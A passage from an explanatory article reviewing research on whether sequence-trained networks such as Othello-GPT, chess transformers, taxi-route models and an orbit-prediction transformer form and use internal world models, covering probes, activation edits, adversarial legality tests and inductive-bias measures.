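The network has only eight layers, so it can't update its board one move at a time, as a person would. A game can have up to 60 moves, and each update would need at least one layer. The network must therefore process many moves in parallel. This makes the experiments strong evidence that it represents the state of the board, but weaker evidence that it has learned a general rule for turning each board into the next. How it computes which discs have been flipped is only partly clear.

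Late in the game, the network doesn't always compute the whole board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer from which they could read the whole board correctly, and the earliest from which they could read all the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game.

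Legal moves may be easier to find when the board is nearly full. An empty square is then more likely to be a legal move, so the network may need only a few facts about the squares around it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since looked for individual neurons that follow simple rules.

However, the network still uses the board in these late positions. When Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board after move 30, the average number of errors was 0.11, compared with 1.99 without an edit. They suggest that the network has several mechanisms for predicting moves, or that it makes an initial prediction in the early layers and uses the board to refine it later.

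### Smaller networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, which had one layer and one attention head, chose a legal move about 95 per cent of the time. The larger ones chose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

They found the same advantage for "mine" and "yours" labels. In the eight-layer network, linear probes reached an accuracy of 90.8 per cent in the first layer and 99.5 per cent in the last three. Probes on the first layer were about equally accurate however many layers followed it. Much of the board is therefore readable even in a one-layer network, though 91 per cent accuracy still means about six wrong squares per board.

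To test whether the networks used the board, Hazineh and colleagues took a partial game with two possible next moves, A and B. They gave the network move B, then changed one layer's activations to represent the board after move A. If the network used that board, its predictions should have become similar to those it makes after move A.

This worked in the middle layers of the eight-layer network, especially early in the game. A network with four layers and a single attention head gave similar results. It didn't work in the one-layer network, although a probe could read most of the board there.

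The one-layer network therefore clearly shows that a board state can be readable without having a detectable effect on the output. This could be because, with only one layer, the board appears just before the network computes its final answer, so no later layers can apply the rules to it. The network must be finding legal moves in some other way, and it still gets about 95 per cent of them right.

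Similarly, in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, probes were almost perfect, but editing the board had no effect on the prediction. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board in the middle layers. Their averages come from only 50 games, so the exact pattern is less certain than the main finding. But anyone who had tested only the last two layers would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use the board.

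### Seven language models

Othello-GPT is a language model only in the sense that it predicts sequences. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven architectures made for text: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They tried each with and without pretraining on ordinary text. When trained on the full set of random games, every version predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Pretraining gave no clear advantage and often made the networks slower to learn the game.

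The amount of training data made a large difference. The versions without previous training on text made illegal predictions 24 to 38 per cent of the time after 20,000 random games, and 14 to 21 per cent after 200,000. With the championship set, which has fewer than 200,000 games, the rate was 4 to 6 per cent. So the original championship network probably did worse than Othello-GPT because it had far fewer games to learn from, although the two were also tested on different games.

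Yuan and Søgaard also asked the networks for two moves in a row. Even with the full set of random games, this raised the error rate to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. They connect the difficulty with strategy and planning, but making a legal move doesn't require a plan. If a network handled its own first move as well as a move in its input, the error rate should only roughly double. The increase was larger, perhaps because the networks are worse at updating the board after their own moves, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

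Their main claim is that the networks achieve up to 99 per cent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". This sounds as if the researchers compared each network's internal board with the real one. In fact, they compared pairs of networks with each other, as follows:

1. They took the activations of two networks from the last layer.
2. They learned a linear map from the first network's activations to the second's, without indicating which activations came from the same position. To do this, they trained a classifier to tell the mapped activations from the second network's own, and adjusted the map until the classifier had trouble doing so.
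3. They refined the map by matching activations that had ended up close together.
4. They measured the cosine similarity of the matched activations on new games. This is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

The detailed similarity results, which range from 72.6 to 97.2 per cent, come from networks trained on only 20,000 games. These networks still made many illegal moves, so their similarity can't show that they had represented the board correctly. Two networks could also be similar because they rely on the same heuristics, or because both keep track of which squares the players have chosen. Without a comparison with untrained networks, it is hard to know how much similarity to expect.

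This is weaker evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, because the measurement doesn't use the true board, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. Their study shows that many architectures can learn to make legal moves, and it suggests that the networks arrive at somewhat similar representations. In the examples they show, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was also next to it on the board, which is a small sign that the networks had learned the layout.

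### One small world and one use for it

Kenneth Li compares Othello-GPT to a crow outside a window that hears two people playing Othello call out their moves. The crow begins to call out legal moves too. Then someone finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the discs on the board, and moving a seed changes the crow's next call. Li claims only that the crow has a representation of the position that people can interpret and use to control its calls, not that it understands the game.

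The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the seeds would be an explicit world model that anyone could see and rearrange, whereas Othello-GPT's is implicit. The network still computes the board position, which isn't given in the list of moves, and uses it to predict which moves are legal. This is a counterexample to the claim that any transformation of knowledge requires facts written out in separate symbols.

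It is a narrow counterexample, though. The argument for explicit representation is mainly about facts with many unforeseeable uses, and Othello-GPT uses its board for only one thing. A network could represent the position well enough to find legal moves but be unable to use it for anything else, such as counting the discs. Vafa and colleagues took networks that played almost only legal moves and trained them on new tasks about Othello. The networks didn't generalise according to the state of the board.

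The conditions were also unusually favourable. The network had about 25 million weights and 20 million games to learn from, and it only had to learn which moves are legal in one small world. Unlike most text, the moves completely determine the state of the world they describe. The experiments show that next-token training can produce a world model that a network uses, but they don't measure how often this happens with ordinary text.

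Finding such a world model in a language model trained on ordinary text would also be harder. The Othello researchers knew the exact board position after every move, but they missed the linear form of Othello-GPT's board representation at first because they labelled the discs as black or white rather than as the current player's or the opponent's. It is much less clear which labels to try for a story or a news report.

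## Does the network use the board that a probe can read?

When researchers edited the board in Othello-GPT's activations, its predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The edits don't show how the network computes the board, or whether it uses anything like the rules of Othello to do so. The experiment also used a network trained on random games. Later studies examined Othello-GPT neuron by neuron and tried the same methods on chess, with conflicting results.

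### A board made from local rules

In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme created by Neel Nanda studied how Othello-GPT gets from the moves to the board and from the board to the legal moves. They published their findings without peer review, and Melanie Mitchell discusses them in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). The students examined individual neurons in the feed-forward steps. Roughly, such a neuron becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, and it then adds a fixed vector to the network's activations.

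They completely decoded one neuron in the second layer. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

"Yours" means that a disc belongs to the player who has just moved. D4 is one of the four central squares, which always hold discs, so the rule applies when the row is full from A4 to D4. Suppose black has just played A4. The move must have trapped white discs, and this row is a likely place. If it trapped discs here, the ones next to A4 are now black. But if all the other discs in the row are white, black trapped nothing here, and the move was legal because it trapped discs along another line. The rule then pushes three squares towards the wrong label.

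To check whether B4 is occupied, the network uses a first-layer neuron that suppresses the A4 neuron. If B4 appears among the earlier moves, three attention heads switch off the suppressing neuron, and the rule can apply.

This neuron covers only one move and three neighbouring squares. The students think the network computes who owns each disc by adding up the effects of many such rules, some of which contradict each other. When the A4 rule was wrong, the correct labels still appeared, but in later layers. On many boards, the probes' readings for a square rose and fell several times over the first five layers before settling.

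The students found similar specialisation in the step from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if the board contains one of certain patterns, such as an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own. There are 1,036 of these patterns. They found 610 neurons that were each active almost exactly when at least one of a few patterns for a particular move was present. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered about three quarters of the patterns. Switching off one neuron usually had little effect, lowering the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

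The students called this collection a "bag of heuristics", but they couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* supports part of their account. Aditya Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a decision tree, which reaches each prediction through up to four yes-or-no questions. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

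They also switched off all the neurons that responded to one pattern. For squares away from the centre, this almost eliminated the move's probability in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore seem to do what their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to find the move. More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer don't fit a short rule.

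### Epicycles or an orrery?

Mitchell was not impressed by the first Othello-GPT experiments, because a nonlinear probe could have computed the board on its own. The results from linear probes changed her mind, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove them. She accepts that the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

However, Mitchell also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use. She compares the students' collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of the planets, rather than to a modern orrery. The rules give mostly accurate answers, but they are tied to particular squares, so they couldn't easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. She suspects that people form more general models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, while a large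 network has room for an enormous number of special rules.

One reply is that a sum of local rules can still be a world model if it yields the right state. The definition that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 requires that a simple function can read the state from the activations, regardless of how they came about. A heuristic that replaces the state also differs from one that helps to compute it. In Ann's story, "name the last room mentioned" gives an answer without locating the key. The A4 rule, by contrast, helps to determine who owns three discs, and the network can then use those discs to find many different moves.

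Participants in an online discussion of the study argued that a transformer could hardly work any other way, because it can't update a finished board one move at a time. If the board after move 20 is ready only in the sixth layer, the calculations for move 21 can't use it until the seventh, when the next board should already be ready. The network therefore has to build each board largely from unfinished information about the earlier ones.

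Another participant pointed out that even a tidy program looks like a series of local checks while it runs. A programmer might write one short loop that tests every square for a legal move. If the hardware runs all the tests at once, an observer would see many separate tests and no loop. The better question is whether a short description could generate all the network's rules. The students' results make this seem unlikely for Othello-GPT, but they decoded too few rules to settle the question.

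*MetaOthello* provides some evidence of abstraction. Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato trained networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. They trained probes on one game to find vectors for editing the network's representation of the board, and these vectors worked nearly as well on the other game. In another test, the second game was ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares. After a rotation, the two sets of board vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random sets. So the networks' representation of the board is not tied to particular tokens. But each network had seen 20 million examples of both games, so this doesn't show that it could adapt to a new one, which is what Mitchell would like to see.

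A collection of imperfect rules should also fail sometimes. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. Its most probable move is nearly always legal, so ordinary accuracy figures don't reflect most of this error.

### A network that learned chess from human games

The successful Othello edits used networks trained on random games, but Nanda and colleagues had poor results with a network trained on games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the set of human games was too small. He turned to chess and downloaded 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site.

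Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict chess records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time. The networks had no information about the board or the rules, but they learned to make legal moves 99.6 and 99.8 per cent of the time, respectively. The larger one scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong program, counting a draw as half a win. Memorised games can't explain this, since every game in a sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

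Linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of 12 kinds of piece, six for the player about to move and six for the opponent. Probes on the larger network classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 74.7 per cent for probes on an untrained one. The untrained figure is high partly because much of a chessboard is empty.

Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, which the board doesn't show. Chess players' Elo ratings estimate their strength from their results. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. Knowing a player's skill helps to predict which legal move they will choose, even though it has no effect on which moves are legal.

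To find out whether the network used its board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it:

1. He found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2.
2. He subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on C2" from the activations in several layers, and left the written record of the game unchanged.
3. He sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they would be legal if the pawn weren't there.

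Across 5,000 positions, 92.0 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal on the changed board. Without the edit, 40.5 per cent were legal, and the illegal ones typically moved the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

Editing the representation of skill also changed how well the network played. Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. Subtracting the resulting vector from the larger network's activations cut its score against Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent. Adding it made little difference in normal games, but raised the score from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began with 20 random moves. A probe classified almost all of these games as played by weak players, so the network had probably been predicting a weak player's moves, and the edit let it use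 more of the ability it already had.

These results suggest that networks trained on human games can also form an internal representation of the board and use it, given enough data. However, the positions tested were much like those in ordinary play, and about 8 per cent of the moves after the edit were still illegal on the changed board.

### An opponent that provokes mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), András Balogh and Márk Jelasity of the University of Szeged looked for positions where such networks fail. They tested whether chess networks are sound. A single illegal reply to a legal sequence of moves shows that a network is not.

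They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish against other programs, and 16 million games from Lichess. The objectives were:

- ordinary next-token prediction;
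- prediction of all the legal options at once, with equal probabilities;
- each of these combined with training a linear probe to read the board from the last layer, so that the network itself also adjusted to make the board easier to read.

The second objective matters because training only on good games does little to teach a network to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since both are rare in those games.

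The networks trained on the larger datasets made legal moves in 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of test positions. Balogh and Jelasity then had them play black against an opponent that made only legal moves. The strongest version of this opponent checks how probable the network's most likely illegal reply would be after each of its legal moves, and plays the move for which that probability is highest. The attack succeeds if, at any point in the game, the network makes an illegal move or predicts that the game is over when it isn't.

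None of the networks were sound. The one trained on next tokens from 10 million random games made 99.86 per cent legal moves on ordinary test games, yet the strongest attack succeeded in 97.2 per cent of games. The Lichess network trained in the same way seemed sturdier, until Balogh and Jelasity replaced the opening moves from its training data with random ones:

| Opening of the game | Opponent plays at random (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
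|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7 | 38–39 |
| 20 random moves | 24.4 | 66.7 |
| 40 random moves | 36.0 | 78.5 |
| 60 random moves | 49.5 | 86.4 |

Attack rates are per game and accuracy figures are per move, so they aren't directly comparable. The Lichess network made legal moves 99.85 per cent of the time. If its mistakes were spread evenly, about 7 per cent of games with 50 replies would contain at least one. The attack succeeds far more often because the mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of position, and a few moves of searching are often enough to reach one.

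Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network hasn't learned the true rules in an abstract form. The increase after random openings supports this conclusion, since the rules of chess are the same however strange the position. We would also expect the increase if the network had learned a large collection of local rules that fit the positions people usually reach. The two researchers repeated the experiment with 24 networks based on a different design, LLaMA, and these were even easier to attack.

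Some of the failures are weak evidence about whether a network tracks the board. About half of the successful attacks on the network trained on 10 million random games made it wrongly predict that the game was over. Many networks trained on all the legal options broke down suddenly after move 150, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity interpret this as evidence that these networks lack a board that is independent of the game's length. But GPT-2, the design they used, learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence. After move 150, the network receives vectors that training never adjusted, which could disrupt its calculations even if it had tracked the pieces well until then.

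A network may make an illegal move even when its internal board is correct. The most frequent errors included moving a piece that couldn't move, for instance because it was blocked or the king was in check, and breaking more complicated rules, such as those for castling. Only an attempt to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece is clear evidence of a mistake about where the pieces are. The contents of the 64 squares also aren't the full state of a chess game, because castling depends on whether the king and rook have moved before.

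### Is the probed board connected to the move?

Balogh and Jelasity also give several kinds of evidence for a stronger claim, that the board a probe can read has little effect on the move in most of their networks.

One opponent chose the legal move that would make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This increased the probe's errors, but the opponent was poor at provoking illegal moves from the network. Against the Lichess network, after 20 random opening moves, it provoked one in only 8.0 per cent of games, compared with 24.4 per cent for an opponent that played at random. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, the first opponent should have provoked more illegal moves.

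They also checked the illegal moves that this opponent did provoke. Only 19 per cent of the Lichess network's illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The network played the rest even though the probed board was accurate enough to rule them out.

Another test compared two gradients in the last layer. The first is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the penalty for the next token, and the second is the equivalent direction for the board. If both predictions depended on the same features, the two directions should often be similar. Their average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034 for all 24 networks, so they were almost perpendicular. This is close to what one would expect from unrelated directions, since two random directions among 768 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude.

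Training a network to make the board readable hardly improved its play. For the Lichess network, this joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0 to almost 100 per cent but changed the share of legal moves by no more than 0.02 percentage points. After 20 random moves, the strongest attack succeeded in 65.9 per cent of games, compared with 66.7 per cent without joint training. Balogh and Jelasity call the effect negligible, which slightly understates it for the most unusual positions. After 60 random moves, the attack's success rate fell from 86.4 to 79.7 per cent. On other datasets, joint training sometimes made a network slightly easier to attack.

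*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* found that access to the board during training helped when there were few games to learn from. In that study, the text included labels for some of the pieces, so every layer could use them as input. By contrast, the joint probe only rewards the network for having the board available at the end.

### Does the layer explain the conflict?

The choice of layer to probe may explain much of the conflict with the Othello edits. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. After that layer, the network only computes a score for each token from weighted sums of the activations. But whether a rook can reach a square depends on whether certain other squares are all empty, and a single weighted sum can't check most such combinations. If a network applies the rules to its board, it must do so before the last layer.

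The near-perpendicular gradients are therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use a board. We would expect them if the network never used the board, but also if it used the board in its middle layers and then kept a copy. The failure of the opponent that targeted the probe is ambiguous in the same way, because disrupting a leftover copy would not harm the network's play.

Karvonen happened to test this directly. He deleted pieces from a single layer of his smaller network at a time and recorded how often the edit succeeded:

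| Layer edited | Moves legal on the changed board (%) |
|---|---|
| First | 7.7 |
| Second | 23.0 |
| Third | 47.6 |
| Fourth | 73.4 |
| Fifth | 85.5 |
| Sixth | 77.2 |
| Seventh | 56.8 |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5 |

Without any edit, 41.0 per cent of the moves were legal on the changed board. An edit in the fifth layer more than doubled this share, while edits in the first two layers lowered it. An edit in the last layer had almost no effect, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu had also found when they edited the last layers of an Othello network.

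This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed for the 24 chess networks. These networks have 12 layers and use a different notation from Karvonen's, and Balogh and Jelasity labelled the pieces as white or black rather than as the current player's or the opponent's. Balogh and Jelasity attacked the probes and compared gradients, but they report no edits to the middle layers. The successful Othello edits don't settle the question either. For example, the *MetaOthello* experiments changed all eight layers at once. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more than necessary and leave single-layer tests to later work.

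The choice of layer also does not explain the illegal moves, because the attacks that provoked them did not need a probe. Karvonen's edits show how a network usually responds when its board changes, whereas the strongest attack is designed to steer towards positions where the network is unreliable. A network could use its board in most positions and still compute it wrongly, or apply the rules to it wrongly, in unusual ones.

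Researchers could separate these possibilities by reading the board from the middle layers just before an attacked network makes an illegal move. A wrong board would suggest that the network had lost track of the pieces. If the board was right, they could edit it and see whether the move changed. A change would suggest that the network uses the board but hasn't fully learned the rules. No change would support Balogh and Jelasity's claim that the board has little to do with the move.

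## Can a model predict accurately with the wrong picture of the world?

The best chess networks nearly always chose a legal move, yet an opponent could steer them into illegal ones. Two studies led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard University found similar failures in networks that predict taxi routes and planetary orbits. The networks predicted the next turn or position almost perfectly, but did badly at tasks that would be easy with a correct street map or Newton's law of gravity. Other researchers have since repeated parts of both studies and attribute some of the failures to how the experiments were designed.

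### Learning Manhattan from directions

In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions such as N, E and SW, followed by a token for the end of the ride. The networks never received the map, so they had to learn from these sequences which turns are possible at each intersection.

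The researchers trained separate transformers on 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and 91 million random walks. They asked each transformer for directions between pairs of places that hadn't occurred together in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes were legal from start to finish. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

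The researchers designed two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode classes to find out whether the networks had learned a coherent map. The state of a ride is its current intersection and destination, so two routes are equivalent if they share both.

The compression test checks whether the network treats routes to the same state alike:

1. Pick a state and two different routes that lead to it.
2. Let the network generate 30 continuations after one of the routes.
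3. Check whether the network gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the other route.

A single turn below the threshold counts as a failure for that pair of routes.

The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the network accepts only after the correct route. Of the continuations that the network accepts after only one route, *precision* is the share that are legal on the map after only that route.

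| Network | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The true map would score 1 throughout. The network trained on random walks comes closest, but it passes the compression test for only half of the states. The same network passed every time when the researchers checked only the next turn. Its predictions for two routes that have met therefore agree on the next turn but can differ after that.

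These scores depend on the probability threshold above which a turn counts as accepted. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the random-walk network's compression score drops to 0.16. At one in a million, it rises to 0.99, but recall drops to 0.11 because the network accepts turns it should reject. At one in 10,000, compression is 0.79 and recall is 0.97, which is much better than the main result suggests but still short of a perfect map's scores. The adversarial chess tests in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* avoid such thresholds.

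The tests are also harder for the networks trained on shortest routes, because the test routes were generated by wandering at random. These networks' low scores may be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

### Streets that don't exist

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. They collected routes for 6,400 pairs of places and fed them to a program that started with the real intersections and no streets. The program added a real street whenever a turn matched one. Otherwise, it made up a street, choosing the one that made the most of the following turns legal. It could not add very long streets or too many at one intersection.

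Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map looks little like Manhattan. Some streets head east when they should run north-west, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

A network with a perfect map would also produce some false streets if it occasionally wrote down the wrong direction. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just random slips. But the map drawn from the network's own routes exaggerates how often errors occur in normal use, because the program chose start and end points at random from the whole city. On such pairs, only 65 to 80 per cent of the networks' routes were legal, compared with over 95 per cent on pairs like those in training.

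### What happens when a street is closed?

A driver with a map can take a detour and continue from wherever it leads. To simulate this, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always making sure that a legal route to the destination remained. The table gives the share of rides that the network still completed legally when the replacement was random:

| Network | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
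|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Routes in the shortest-route training set had about 38 turns on average. If the test rides were about as long, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would have left roughly 68 per cent of them with no detour. The network completed 69 per cent, so it probably failed on most rides that had even one detour.

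The random-walk network handled detours much better. Even when the researchers forced the turn it rated least likely, instead of a random one, it completed 93 per cent of rides with detours at half of the turns and 51 per cent with detours at three quarters.

The same pattern appeared when Vafa and colleagues tested the two original Othello-GPT networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction scores, and it handled forced moves almost perfectly. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its moves at random, it completed only 5 per cent of games legally. Random data probably help because they include many situations that a sensible driver or player would avoid. But both random datasets were far larger, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from variety.

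The researchers also gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but passed the compression test 21 per cent of the time. It often judged the same new clue possible after one set of statements and impossible after an equivalent set. The best of the eight models scored 53 per cent. All eight are now at least two years old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

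### Knowing the corner but losing the way

Later work suggests that the taxi networks often correctly represent that two routes have met, but make mistakes afterwards. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) tests a network called TaxiGPT on pairs of routes that meet at the same intersection. Moving the destination farther away lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the routes stayed the same. The correct intersection could still be read from the activations in 99.8 per cent of cases. The longer continuations took the network into unfamiliar kinds of rides, where it lost track of its position and made illegal turns.

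So a low compression score may mean that the network recognises the shared intersection but fails to update its position reliably on the way from there. This is still a serious defect in a world model in the stronger sense, which includes how the state changes, because a good model of this kind should keep track of position even when the destination is far away.

The training method matters too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a network trained on the shortest-route data to predict several tokens at once shows better compression and handles detours better, though the detour test replaced only 1 per cent of turns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses 48 narrow layers for the taxi data instead of the original network's 12 wider ones, because extra depth helps transformers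 track state.

### What does a network learn from a few examples?

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced a test of how a network learns something new. A few examples never determine the answers to all other cases, so every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some kinds of function over others. If a network has learned that the state is what matters, it should tend to settle on functions of the state.

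Their *inductive bias probe* uses fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new data. The researchers give each state a random answer, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of inputs with these answers. They repeat this with new random answers and a fresh copy each time, then compare the copies' predictions for other inputs.

Suppose we do this for the walker on three positions, using three datasets. We test four histories. L and LRL leave the walker on the left, while R and RLR leave it on the right. The last four columns give the predictions of the fine-tuned copies:

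| Dataset | True answer for left | True answer for right | L | LRL | R | RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score for *respecting* state, or R-IB, is the share of same-state input pairs for which the predictions agree. Each dataset has two such pairs, L with LRL and R with RLR, which gives six comparisons in total. The predictions agree in all of them except L with LRL in dataset 2, so R-IB is 5/6, or about 0.83.

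The score for *distinguishing* states, or D-IB, is one minus the share of pairs of inputs in different states for which the predictions agree. Each dataset has four such pairs, which makes 12 comparisons in total. The predictions agree for none of the pairs in dataset 1, two in dataset 2 and all four in dataset 3, so D-IB is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5.

Both scores are necessary because a network that always answered 1 would get a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. A learner that always gave the true answers would get a D-IB of only 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67, because dataset 3 gives both positions the same answer. The published scores are adjusted so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are uninformative.

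The real experiments used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The walker moved along a line of two to five positions and could also stand still. Scores were high for short lines and fell as the line grew. With five positions, a transformer always predicted a legal move but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

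### Boards with the same legal moves

On the small Othello tasks, Vafa and colleagues compared networks already trained on 20 million games with networks of the same design that started from random weights. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs related to recurrent networks.

| Design | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on games | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
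| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on games made four of the five designs more likely to treat histories that lead to the same board alike, but had no clear effect on the fifth, the transformer. It made all five worse at distinguishing different boards.

The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since a network only has to predict those at each step. To test this, they compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves with pairs that didn't. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others, and every other design also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often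 wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the true board.

The evidence for this grouping has a weakness. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also alike in other ways, and a learner naturally gives similar boards similar answers. The random answers in the datasets work against this tendency, because they can be opposite for two boards that differ by one disc. A network with a perfect internal board could therefore still get a low D-IB. This explains the transformer's R-IB less easily, since two histories that lead to the same board should get the same answer however the network treats similar boards.

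The inputs also covered only a small part of Othello. They came from 210 ten-move openings, all containing the same moves in different orders, which prevents a network from doing well just by checking which squares the players have chosen.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

The orbit experiment in the same study was inspired by the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for many other phenomena:

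*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's law of gravitation.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens, which gave the planets' positions at regular intervals. The predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, the mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays put.

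In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After the researchers fine-tuned the network on small datasets whose answers depended only on this state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. After it had seen 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and had a program search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five formulas, including these two:

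- *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))
- *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

The cosine formula doesn't contain the distance. To check that the task was possible, the researchers gave the true state to a very simple learner, which based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from this learner's predictions for all five samples.

The five formulas are strong evidence that the fine-tuned network did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it constructs a different law for each sample. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are simply bad, it may return a different odd one each time.

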